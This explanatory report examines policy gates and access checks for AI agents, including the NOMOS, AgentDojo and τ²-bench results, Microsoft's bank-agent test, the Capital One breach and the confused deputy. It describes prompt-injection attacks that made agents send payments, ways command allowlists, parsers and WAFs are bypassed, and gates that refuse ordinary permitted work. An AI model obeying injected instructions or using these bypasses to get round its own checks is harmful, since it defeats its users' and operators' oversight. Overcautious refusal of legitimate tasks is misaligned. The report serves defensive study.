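With the gate, which refused 226 attempts, the airline agent made a third as many changes, but its success rate rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent. That gain could be chance, but the agent also became significantly more likely to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row. In the shop, success fell from 52.4 to 50.2 percent, a difference well within chance. For a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, working under the same ten airline rules, the violation rate fell from 86.9 to 7.1 percent, although the model made only 28 changes in 250 conversations.

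The size of the improvement depends on how one reads a single sentence of the policy. Most of the violations were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. If each change needs its own confirmation, the airline agent without a gate broke the policy in 66.3 percent of its changes. If one confirmation can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the figure is 36.8 percent, and the retail figure falls from 30.8 to 13.6 percent. A human employee can decide case by case, but the gate has to apply one reading every time, and the people who wrote the policy may never have considered the question.

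The hand-written checker had errors too. Yu and colleagues had a frontier model judge 160 calls, and it agreed with the checker only about half the time, no more often than expected by chance. They then reviewed 77 disagreements. In 30, the model made a factual error, such as calling a booking made 23 hours earlier too old for the 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 came from different readings of the policy, mostly about confirmation, and one remained unresolved. The other three were mistakes in the checker, which had missed a refund to the wrong card and two exchanges of an item for itself. Adding two rules for these cases raised the measured violation rate of the gated retail agent from 3.3 to 6.9 percent.

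All three violations that got through the airline gate concerned baggage charges. Of the 40 that got through in retail, 21 broke the two clauses about refunds and exchanges, for which the compiler had produced no rule. Another 14 were unconfirmed changes, nearly all because the confirmation rule didn't cover the tool that edits a customer's address. In the other five, the agent changed an order without looking it up first.

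NOMOS drew candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy. If the compiler skips a clause, no error message appears, and the gate allows whatever the clause forbids.

### What the rules refused

τ²-bench flatters a gate in one respect: a forbidden change usually makes the task fail anyway, so blocking it costs nothing. AgentDojo gives a better idea of the cost, because it also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. It has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page for each of its four settings and compiled that.

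| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be chance, but the loss in Slack makes the agent nearly useless. The most important rule there lets the agent act only on people, channels and links that the user has named. An ordinary request, such as summarizing an article that a colleague posted and sending it to the team, requires opening a link that the user never typed. The rule can't separate this request from an attack, which also directs the agent to a link or channel that it found by reading.

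Results are better in banking because users usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid them before. But in one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the account number appears only there. The gate blocks the attacker's payment and the real one for the same reason.

Some unwanted actions still went through. In 8 of 288 banking trials, the agent sent a payment that an attacker had requested. The policy permitted these payments because the recipient was already in the user's transaction history. In one travel trial, the agent created a calendar event for an attacker. The written policy allowed only events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had requested some change. The user had asked for an email, which was enough to satisfy the rule.

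Yu and colleagues also reran Progent, in which a model writes permission rules for each user request, on the banking tasks with the same agent. With Progent, 5.6 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5 percent of ordinary tasks. With NOMOS, 0.0 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 70.8 percent of ordinary tasks. Twelve of Progent's 16 failures came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without giving the account number. Rules based on such a request can't specify who should get the money. NOMOS based its rule on the bank's policy, which applies however the user phrases a request.

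This comparison favors NOMOS because its developers ran it, using a policy they wrote themselves and revised once after looking at ordinary runs (those without attacks). They also could rerun only the automatic version of Progent, for which Progent's developers report a 1.0 percent attack success rate across AgentDojo. With only 16 ordinary tasks, the difference in completed work could be due to chance. The compiler and the gate are proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't regenerate them.

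### How often a block is right

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) checked individual gates for false blocks. They wrote the gates by hand, as small Python functions that read the database before the agent changes it, and tested them on the airline tasks with GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the blocked call.

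| What the gate checks | Blocks | Correct | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reservation is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| The agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage changes follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy restrictions | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 | 100% |

With four of these gates (all but the one for basic economy), the agent's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent.

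The gates help because the airline's tools are permissive. The cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it without checking the policy. In 78 percent of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error, so the agent had no reason to try something else. A refusal from a gate gives the agent that reason. In one task, the customer lies about the circumstances to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16.

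The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the gain. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, but it was part of the set that produced the gain, so a team that watched only the overall success rate would have had no reason to remove it. Removing the baggage gate from the full set of five raised success by about three points. Removing the passenger gate, which was never wrong, raised it by about as much, so differences of this size may be noise.

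Reddy and colleagues used the shop as a control because its tools already refuse most forbidden changes. The success rate in the shop fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37 of 64. The difference could be chance, but they trace most of it to a bug in a gate, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. If a tool already enforces a rule, a gate for the same rule can't prevent anything new, and any mistake in the gate adds a false block.

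A correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a permitted way to do the job. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five runs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with five Qwen models, most of them small, behind its own gate. When the gate reported only that a call had not run, one model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. When the gate also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation, the same model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, the share of blocked actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent with the more detailed message, though many of the rest were actions that should not have been carried out at all.

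Agents can also give up too soon. In one NOMOS conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking tool rejected it over a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it blamed a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the rule, arguing that a retry may differ from what the customer approved.

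Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the same tasks they had developed them for, which limits their results. When they tried GPT-5.2, a much stronger model though no longer a current one, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they ran that test only once. The benefit should shrink as models break fewer rules, but the number of false blocks may not fall, because a good model's correct requests also have to pass the baggage gate.

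### Vague sentences and missing rules

Vague guidelines can mislead models that write rules for agents, just as loose descriptions misled GPT-4 when it wrote access policies. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for several agents, including a simulated household robot. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. The researchers' handwritten rule stops the robot only when it would pour onto something that is not on a list of things that may get wet.

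Other rules were too narrow. A rule about putting down a lit candle in the wrong place didn't check whether the robot was holding a lit candle. The rule o1 wrote for an agent that runs code protected the sensitive files in its examples but not similar files elsewhere. Its rule for a self-driving car applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

Wang and colleagues give the robot rules a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. Precision is normally the share of blocks that were justified, and recall the share of risky actions that were blocked. But they describe 95.56 percent as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, so the labels look swapped. If so, about three in ten blocks stopped safe tasks. The rules o1 wrote for the code agent stopped 87.26 percent of risky cases, and those for the car worked in five of eight scenarios. Today's models are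 far stronger than o1 and would probably avoid some of these errors.

Giving rules more information doesn't necessarily make them better. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a system that uses logical rules to decide which tools an agent may have at all. Ravindran and Deochake tested it on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. When the rules could draw on each tool's description and its behavior in tests, they rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, although they put restrictions on all eight harmless tools. When the rules could also draw on an analysis of the source code, they rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones. One of those two was a program for controlling a computer's terminal. The rules rejected it because it could run other programs and capture the screen, which such a program has to do.

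Ravindran and Deochake warn that their rules, though deterministic, don't prove that the policy is complete. In their tests, the full rules gave the correct decision in all 20 scenarios, which isn't surprising since they designed the rules and scenarios together. They then removed the rules about combinations of tools, such as reading private records and then posting to an outside service, from a conventional program that enforced the same policy. The program allowed four harmful sequences, even though it still had every fact about the tools.

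### Which sentences code can decide

Reddy and colleagues restrict their method to "state-decidable" rules, which code can check using only the current state of the database and the arguments of the call. Much of an airline or retail policy is state-decidable, but some sentences require other information.

| Requirement | What the gate needs | Can code decide it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most five passengers per reservation | The call's arguments | Yes |
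| Only delivered orders can be returned | The order's status in the database | Yes |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | A log of earlier calls | Yes, if the gate keeps one |
| The customer must have agreed to this change | A record of consent | Yes, but something has to create the record from the conversation |
| The customer's reason for canceling must be one that the insurance covers | The reason, sorted into a category | Yes, but somebody has to sort it |
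| A code change must do what a written requirement asks | An understanding of both | No |

The last example comes from *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which classes it as something a policy engine can't check by comparing fields. An engine can check whether a log records a human review, but that record doesn't show whether the reviewer was right.

Researchers disagree about whether the kind of guard code that Zwerdling and colleagues generate can check rules that depend on earlier events. *PolicyGuard* (2026) claims it can't, because the code doesn't receive the chat history. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the same guards as able to use the history, but only once the agent proposes a call that they cover. Either way, the limit comes from what a particular system gives its guards, since code can check a log as easily as a database. For example, the gate by Sankar and colleagues has operators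 that check whether something happened just before, at any earlier time, or continuously since some event.

Consent is harder to check in code because users give it in ordinary conversation. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of an action and then get a yes. Yu and colleagues' checker looks for the yes but ignores the list, because they found no way to verify the list in code. One test in their AgentDojo gate checks whether the user requested a change by searching the user's messages for certain verbs, such as "update" or "pay". When a user asked the agent to "add an event", the gate refused because the user had used none of those verbs.

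Sankar and colleagues designed their gate around a separate confirmation screen, where the customer approves one specific call with its exact arguments, so that code can check the approval exactly. In their experiments, however, another model stood in for the screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. They prove mathematically that the gate follows its rules, but the proofs don't cover the step from conversation to consent or the step from the written policy to the rules. The rules, which a model drafted and people corrected, covered only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. Two rules were stricter than the policy, and one of them, which limits how often the agent may modify an order, was involved in 158 blocked calls.

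A company can make some policy sentences decidable by changing its procedures, for example by adding a confirmation button or a form for choosing a cancellation reason. For the rest, it can use a model as the judge, as in *PolicyGuard*, where a model reads the whole conversation before each change. When Yu and colleagues built a similar system, the airline agent completed about as many tasks as with their gate, but conversations took 74 percent longer on average. With a local model as the judge, the agent completed 16 percent of tasks in all five attempts, half as many as with the gate.

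## Actions the rules do not cover

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, an August 2026 post for developers, describes a demonstration AI agent that handles support requests at a bank. The agent's gate for deposit accounts ran on the server, followed fixed rules and had passed its tests. It automatically covered the deposit accounts of new VIP clients. But the services for loans, brokerage and client records had shipped later and never called the gate. The agent could therefore require authorization before discussing a client's savings, then disclose the same client's loan file without it.

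In a coverage failure like this one, the rule is right and the check works, but some route to the same effect bypasses the check. The gate covered one in four of the bank's services. Because the others were added after the gate, the policy had also fallen behind the system, a problem discussed in the section on outdated policies. The uncovered part can also be a quantity, as at Citigroup, which had no limit on total order value (discussed in the section on overrides).

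### One rule for four services

Microsoft found the gap with ASSERT, a tool that turns a written requirement into test conversations. The requirement was for verified authorization before the agent read or changed the data of anyone in a sensitive risk tier, and it named no service. ASSERT generated requests about all four kinds of record, with varying pressure from the customer, and ran them through the live agent. It also recorded the tool calls, because the agent's final reply doesn't show whether the authorization came before the agent read the data.

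Microsoft then ran three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts. The original broke the requirement in 8 percent of cases. A stronger prompt reduced that to 6 percent, and a rule written in the policy language Rego reduced it to 0. None of the three refused anything it should have allowed. The rule uses Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), which runs checks at set points, such as just after a tool call. All four services attach a risk tier to their records, and the rule withholds any record whose tier is "high net worth", "VIP" or "restricted", so it needs no list of customers or separate code for each service.

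If those percentages refer to all 72 prompts, the three versions failed about six, four and zero times. The difference between six and four could easily be chance. Zero failures in 72 independent trials would normally be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 4 percent, but here they are stronger evidence, because a rule that withholds one VIP's loan record will withhold every loan record with the same label, however the customer phrases the request.

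The original 8 percent understates the gap. Three of the four services had no gate, so the rate presumably stayed low because the language model often asked for authorization anyway. Someone who found that the loan service was unguarded could keep sending it requests until one went through.

The new rule may also have gaps. The part Microsoft published treats a record with no risk tier as "standard" and applies only to tools on a list. A fifth service could repeat the original failure if its developers left out the tier or if nobody added its tools to the list.

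Microsoft also found a failure that no such rule could fix. Some customers pressured the agent by claiming an authority that nobody had verified. Their requests were well formed, and no field distinguished them from legitimate ones, so a rule had nothing to test. Microsoft instead used a classifier, a model that judges each request. On 120 new cases, the classifier and a hardened prompt each eliminated the violations. But with the hardened prompt, the agent mishandled 47 percent of permitted requests, for example by refusing them. With the classifier, it mishandled 27 percent, the same as the original agent.

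All the test cases were synthetic. Microsoft, which was presenting its own tools, notes that the results illustrate a method and do not measure how common these failures are in real deployments.

### Capital One

In March 2019, an outsider copied data from the US bank Capital One on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications, and it included about 140,000 Social Security numbers. The bank found out in July, after an outside researcher reported what the bank calls a "configuration vulnerability".

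The news site Krebs on Security interviewed almost a dozen security experts, one with inside knowledge of the investigation, and described two faults. Capital One ran a web application firewall (WAF) on servers rented from AWS, and a misconfiguration let an outsider get the WAF to relay requests to an internal AWS service that gives each server temporary credentials. The WAF's role, the set of permissions behind those credentials, also allowed it to list and read the files in any of the bank's storage buckets, far more access than a firewall needs.

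According to Doppler's *Understanding cybersecurity at multiple levels* (2025), encryption didn't protect the data because the same role had permission to decrypt it, and the intruder took about 700 buckets of application data.

The storage service checked these requests and allowed them because they came with valid credentials for a role that had permission to read the files. The bank surely intended to keep strangers from reading its customers' applications, but nothing on the route through the firewall checked whether the person who had started the request was entitled to the data. The role's permissions were also too broad, which was a specification error.

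Without the WAF, an enforcement layer, the intruder would not have had this way in. Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare, pointed out that the WAF's default rules could detect about a dozen kinds of attack, but not this kind, called server-side request forgery.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

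Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

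Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Its programmers couldn't have told it to avoid the system directory, because that directory's name didn't exist when they wrote the code. The code was correct at first and became wrong when Tymshare added the extra permission. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

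Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, but could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two. But some applications needed more than two sources, and resources other than files also needed protection. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

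Capital One's firewall was in the same position as the compiler. It acted for visitors to the bank's website, but it also had its own role at AWS, and the storage service checked only that role.

An AI agent that reads email could easily make the same mistake, because it holds its user's permissions while it processes text from strangers. If it obeys a planted instruction to send someone a file, a gate that checks only whether the user may send that file will allow it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents on the web will create confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". Semgrep sells security software and so has a commercial interest in this prediction, but the agents do have the same structural weakness. A gate can guard against this if, like FORGE, it also checks what influenced the request.

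### Who was responsible for the breach

Everyone agrees that Capital One's firewall was misconfigured, but not on how much of the breach that explains. Dark Reading's *Capital One Breach Affects 100M US Citizens, 6M Canadians* reported that the company at first described a "highly sophisticated individual" who had exploited a specific vulnerability in Capital One's configuration. Experts told Krebs on Security that the methods had been well understood for years. *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, by Neto, Madnick and colleagues, found from court records that the intruder had written a program to search for misconfigured firewalls. Prosecutors also accused her of taking data from more than 30 other organizations, which suggests that Capital One's mistake was not unusual.

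Amazon held its customer responsible. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes an August 2019 letter in which Stephen Schmidt, AWS's chief security officer, blamed the firewall's configuration and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". He argued that request forgery was only one of several ways the intruder could have reached the data after getting through the firewall. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden replied that Amazon shared the blame because it had known about the problem, and because Google had protected its cloud against such attacks since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. An AWS spokesperson called this a publicity attempt.

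Both sides could be right. Capital One configured the firewall and chose the role's permissions, but a check in Amazon's credential service would have covered relayed requests from every customer's servers, while repairing the firewall protects only Capital One. Johnson said AWS could have required extra identifying information with each request, as Google did, though he acknowledged that this might break a lot of existing software. The role's permissions matter whichever side is right, because credentials that couldn't open the storage would have been of little use to the intruder. Amazon promised afterwards to scan for problems with its customers' firewalls, according to SecureWorld.

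According to Doppler's summary, *A Systematic Analysis of the Capital One Data Breach* (Khan, Kabanov and colleagues, 2023) covers nine levels of responsibility, from the web application firewall up to federal regulators. The technical faults it identifies also include weak monitoring and missing safeguards against request forgery. At higher levels, it finds that the team that assigned permissions belonged to the IT department, which was separate from information security, and that the head of security had no direct channel to the board.

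An analyst could list similar organizational faults at many companies that haven't had a breach, so the list can't show which faults led to this one. Regulators did agree that the problems began long before the attack. The OCC (2020), which supervises US national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before it moved to the cloud, and for being slow to correct the problems. Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) adds that the failures dated from 2015 and that the bank's internal audit had missed "numerous weaknesses". No court has divided the blame, and BTW Media notes that the consumer lawsuit ended in a settlement rather than a trial.

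### How often checks are missing

The largest data set on web applications comes from the nonprofit OWASP. Its widely used list of security risks, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications and ranks broken access control first. On average, 3.73 percent of the applications had at least one of the 40 weaknesses in this category.

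OWASP collected its counts separately for each weakness, so 3.73 percent is probably the average rate for a single weakness. The share of applications with at least one of the 40 would then be higher. If each weakness affected 3.73 percent of applications independently of the others, the share would be 78 percent. Weaknesses tend to cluster in badly built applications, so the true share is probably lower, but it can't be calculated from the published average. The average also can't support the figure of 100 percent in a 2026 blog post that shares OWASP's title, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*.

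The category also covers more than missing checks; it now includes server-side request forgery, for example. OWASP warns that its data are largely limited to what automated tools can test. Missing authorization is hard for these tools to detect, because a page that shows a customer someone else's invoice looks like a working page unless the tool knows whose invoice it is.

*PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) looks for missing permission checks more directly, by analyzing the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The version it examined had 15.8 million lines of code and hundreds of permission checks. Linux has no document that lists which check should protect which operation, so PeX infers this from the code. It traces the routes from the calls that ordinary programs can make to each sensitive function. If a permission check comes before the function on one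 route but not on another, PeX reports the difference.

One of the errors *PeX* found concerns the name of a running program. A program can change its name through a dedicated system call, which has its own permission check, or by writing the new name to a special file. The conference slides for *PeX* show that writing to the file triggers only the general check on file writes. An administrator who blocked the system call could easily and mistakenly believe that programs could no longer change their names.

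A more serious error affected symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The ordinary call for reading a link checks whether the program may read it. But a program could also read a link through ioctl, a catch-all call for special operations, and on one file system that call checked only whether the program could use ioctl. The kernel's developers confirmed the error but disagreed about whether it mattered, because reading a link this way required administrator privileges. Zhang and colleagues thought it mattered, since Linux's security modules are supposed to limit the damage even when an attacker has taken over a program with those privileges.

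PeX produced about 2,100 groups of warnings. Zhang and colleagues reviewed them by hand and reported 36 errors, of which the developers confirmed 14. Eleven of the 14 were missing checks, one was an inconsistency between routes, and two were redundant checks, which do not allow unauthorized access. *Automatic Permission Check Analysis for Linux Kernel*, a later version of the study, raised the totals to 45 reported and 17 confirmed.

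Some of the rejected reports still pointed to a possible problem. PeX had found two places where the kernel read files without a check whose name suggested that it covered such reads. The developers replied that the check was only for firmware and kernel modules. Zhang and colleagues found no documentation of that limit, and they found another part of the kernel that used the check for other files. An administrator who relied on the check's name could have written a policy that didn't work.

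Lu, Pakki and Wu (2019), in *Detecting Missing-Check Bugs via Semantic- and Context-Aware Criticalness and Constraints Inferences*, searched a slightly later kernel for missing security checks of all kinds, not only permission checks. They found 278 new bugs, and developers confirmed 151 of their patches. The kernel already had more than 400,000 such checks, so they found about seven bugs for every 10,000 existing checks. That figure is a lower bound on what was missing, and even a low rate offers little protection because an attacker needs just one unguarded route.

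Repairs can leave similar gaps. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) identifies a class of Linux security fixes in which developers corrected one component but missed similar ones. Its detection method uses the pattern of a known fix to search the rest of the kernel for places that need the same change. At Microsoft's imaginary bank, the equivalent mistake would be adding the deposit gate to the loan service but not to brokerage.

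### Ways to close the gaps

OWASP, in a list reprinted by Shoulder, advises developers to build access control once and reuse it throughout the application. That would help, but Microsoft's deposit gate may well have been reusable, and it still failed because the later services didn't call it. A choke point is stronger because it puts the check on a path that every request has to take. The AWS gateway described earlier does this for the tools behind it, so it intercepts calls to a newly connected tool even if the developer hasn't thought about authorization.

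A choke point covers only what passes through it, and it has to be where the check can determine what a request will do. That placement is difficult in Linux. Every program has to go through the kernel to reach a file, but a check at the entrance to ioctl has to handle a call that can start hundreds of unrelated operations. The developers therefore put 190 security hooks deeper in the code, close to the operations, where it's easier to leave an operation unchecked. A tool that lets an agent run arbitrary commands poses the same difficulty, because one permitted call can have almost any effect.

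Default deny means that the layer refuses whatever no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles in 1975, and the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* describe it as basing access on "permission rather than exclusion". Its main advantage is that users will complain if an administrator forgets to permit something, whereas under a policy that allows whatever no rule forbids, an attacker may be the first to notice a missing rule.

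Microsoft's rule could apply this principle by treating records that lack a risk tier as restricted instead of standard. A new service whose developers forgot to set the tier would then stop working on its first day, and they would find out why. However, the rule would also block more actions that it should allow. A similarly strict rule made the Slack agent nearly useless in the NOMOS tests, and people who face that many refusals will look for a way to switch the rule off.

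Default deny doesn't help with a route that has no check, because the default applies only when a check runs. Even if the deposit gate had refused everything by default, the loan service would have been just as open. Default deny wouldn't have stopped the Capital One breach either, because the firewall's role had explicit permission to read the files.

Generated tests can find routes that nobody thought to list. ASSERT starts from the requirement, so its tests depend less on developers' assumptions about where the risk lies than a handwritten suite does. But it can only test the tools the agent has in the test environment. It also relies on a model to judge what happened, and 72 conversations can't try many sequences of actions. A team could add a cruder test that calls every registered tool on a sensitive record without authorization and fails if any call returns a record.

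PeX examines the code itself, so it doesn't depend on conversations. But it can also miss errors, because it identifies a function as needing protection only from a route where a check already exists. If the developers forgot the check on every route, there is no difference to report. The same would be true at the bank if none of the four services had a gate. Analysts also have to sort through many warnings, about 2,100 groups for 14 confirmed errors.

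The most reliable remedy is to remove a program's permission instead of checking how the program uses it. If Capital One's firewall had been unable to read the storage, the bank would not have needed a rule to detect relayed requests to read it. Least privilege works even against routes nobody has discovered yet.

Hardy's solution goes further and ties each permission to a specific object. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, which is a token that identifies that one file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler another capability for the debugging output. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one on, and typing the file's name would not let the compiler write to it. Hardy reports that systems built entirely on capabilities were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, but warns that some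 systems that added capabilities to the traditional mechanisms ended up with the disadvantages of both.

Someone still has to decide which powers a job requires and keep that decision up to date. The compiler was safe until Tymshare gave it one more permission for a sensible reason. Some jobs also require dangerous powers. The bank's support agent has to read client records and write to customers, and a model that legitimately holds both powers can be tricked into sending one client's record to another. Capabilities would have prevented Hardy's accident because the compiler's code determines which capability it uses for each output. In an AI agent, the language model makes that choice, unless the developers also take it away from the model.

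## Filters that read an action differently from the system that carries it out

A filter and the application behind it each interpret a request with their own code. If their interpretations differ, the filter applies a correct rule to the wrong action, as when the refund gate counted in cents and the payment service in dollars. They can also parse the same number differently. Suppose the gate caps refunds at $500 and was written for American users. It reads the text "1.250" as $1.25 and allows the refund. The payment service, written for German users, who put a point between thousands, then pays out $1,250.

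The gate described earlier computes f(P, a, F) for an action a, but it receives a message s. It derives an action g(s) from the message and returns f(P, g(s), F). The system then performs e(s), the action it derives from the same message. Even if g and e are both deterministic, they can disagree, and the gate's decision is reliable only if g(s) and e(s) agree on everything the rules depend on.

### Where the readings part

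A filter and the system that carries out an action can first read it differently during parsing, when software splits a message into its parts. Google's *Policy engine*, documentation for the coding agent Gemini CLI, warns that a harmless-looking server name can cause this problem. The agent names each outside tool by joining a fixed prefix, the server's name and the tool's name with underscores. To apply a rule, the policy parser splits that name at the first underscore after the prefix. If a server is called "my_server", the parser takes its name to be "my", and rules for the server can "fail silently". Google advises against using underscores in server names.

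The next step is normalization, which converts different spellings of the same thing into one standard form. A file can have several paths if symbolic links lead to it, so a rule that blocks one path can be bypassed through another unless the gate works out where each path leads. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, checks both the path that the model requested and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. Before version 2.1.268, a rule that blocked a folder under a linked name didn't cover the folder's real location.

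Some filters also examine only the first part of a long request, while the application reads all of it, as with Cloudflare's request-size limit (discussed in the section on crashes and bad settings). Claude Code's analysis has a limit of 10,000 characters, but it handles longer commands more cautiously by asking the user about them.

Even a correct reading can go out of date before the system acts on it. If two refund requests for the same order arrive together, the gate can approve both because neither refund has been made yet, and the customer gets the money twice.

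### WAFFLED

*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) measured parsing differences between web application firewalls (WAFs) and the applications behind them. It tested five widely used WAFs, with default settings, in front of small applications built with popular web frameworks. A program generated requests containing an undisguised attack that all five WAFs normally block. It then varied only the rest of the request, so that any failure would come from how the WAF read it.

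A request counted as a bypass only if the WAF let it through and the application then recovered the attack from it. Most WAFs pass on malformed requests that they can't parse. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests would have counted as bypasses, although many were too garbled for any application to use.

From 373,670 requests, Akhavani and colleagues confirmed 1,207 discrepancies, after discarding those with unnecessary changes. Of these, 557 were in JSON and 299 in XML, two formats for structured data, and 351 were in multipart, the format browsers use to upload files. Every framework they tested was affected. The abstract lists all five WAFs as bypassed, but the results show no bypasses of the AWS WAF.

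Each of the 1,207 discrepancies belongs to a particular pair of a WAF and a framework, so one flaw in a WAF can be counted several times. The researchers sort the discrepancies into 24 classes. The tests date from 2024. The affected suppliers acknowledged the reports, and Cloudflare said it was working on a fix. AWS's clean result is good evidence that a WAF can avoid these errors.

An attacker can also choose a format that the WAF reads badly, if the website accepts it. To test how many websites accept a different format, Akhavani and colleagues took the password-reset pages of 100 popular websites and excluded about half, for example because they weren't in English. More than two-thirds of the rest used the ordinary format for web forms. The researchers sent those requests again as multipart, and more than 90 percent of the sites responded the same way as before. That percentage is probably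 based on the 35 or so sites that used the ordinary format, and on about 50 at most. The sample is large enough to show that accepting both formats is common, but too small to give a precise figure.

### Rules about the text of a command

Coding agents do much of their work by sending text to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Users can write rules about that text. For example, Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* describes a check in Gemini CLI that splits a chain of commands and compares the beginning of each one with a list.

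What a command does depends not only on its text but also on the files it uses, the settings in force and the program behind the name. For example, a command that runs a project's tests executes whatever code is in the test files when it runs.

Several makers concede this in their documentation. Anthropic writes that a rule against a command covers the form its model usually produces and isn't "a security boundary around the program". Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes automatic command approval in the code editor VS Code as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". One reason is that VS Code parses commands for the shells zsh and fish with the grammar of bash, a different shell. Cursor calls its modes for running commands, including an allowlist, "best-effort guardrails". Lecture slides from UT Austin explain that such rules govern the tool call, not the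 processes it starts, and that they protect against accidents.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) summarizes a study called ShellSieve, in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists failed, depending on the kind of workaround.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the command checkers of eight coding agents. Li gave each command to the agent's unmodified checker and also ran it in an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed. A command counted as a violation if the checker allowed it and its effects broke the policy. Li traced the violations to 17 causes, including an error in an open-source parser that two of the agents use.

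Better parsing would not have prevented all of these failures. In 55 of the test cases, the commands used only programs that the policy listed as read-only, but their arguments made those programs write files or start other programs. Each of the eight checkers allowed between 9 and 47 of these cases, even though it identified the same start and end of each command as the shell did. One could equally call this a specification error, because whoever listed those programs as read-only was wrong about what they can do.

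Li then ran all eight agents with two recent language models, and forbidden effects occurred in all 16 combinations. In two of these, both with the same agent, the default settings already allowed the actions. Li's prompts asked for the commands directly, so the trials show that the gates can fail, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use.

When a text rule wrongly approves a command, it can also remove the sandbox that could have limited the damage. Many coding agents run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, an "allow" rule in its coding agent, Codex, lets a matching command run outside the sandbox. Li found that this happened even when the user had chosen a read-only sandbox. The sandbox alone prevented lasting changes to files in all 55 cases, but the allow rules would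 have switched it off for 39 of them. Li calls this a defect, but OpenAI documents running commands outside the sandbox as the purpose of the rules.

### Changes between the check and the use

Programmers call the refund problem a time-of-check to time-of-use error. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for potential errors of this kind in 66 AgentDojo tasks that take at least two tool calls. They found them in 56 tasks, where the agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts as if it hadn't changed. They judged this by hand from the correct sequence of calls and did not stage any attacks.

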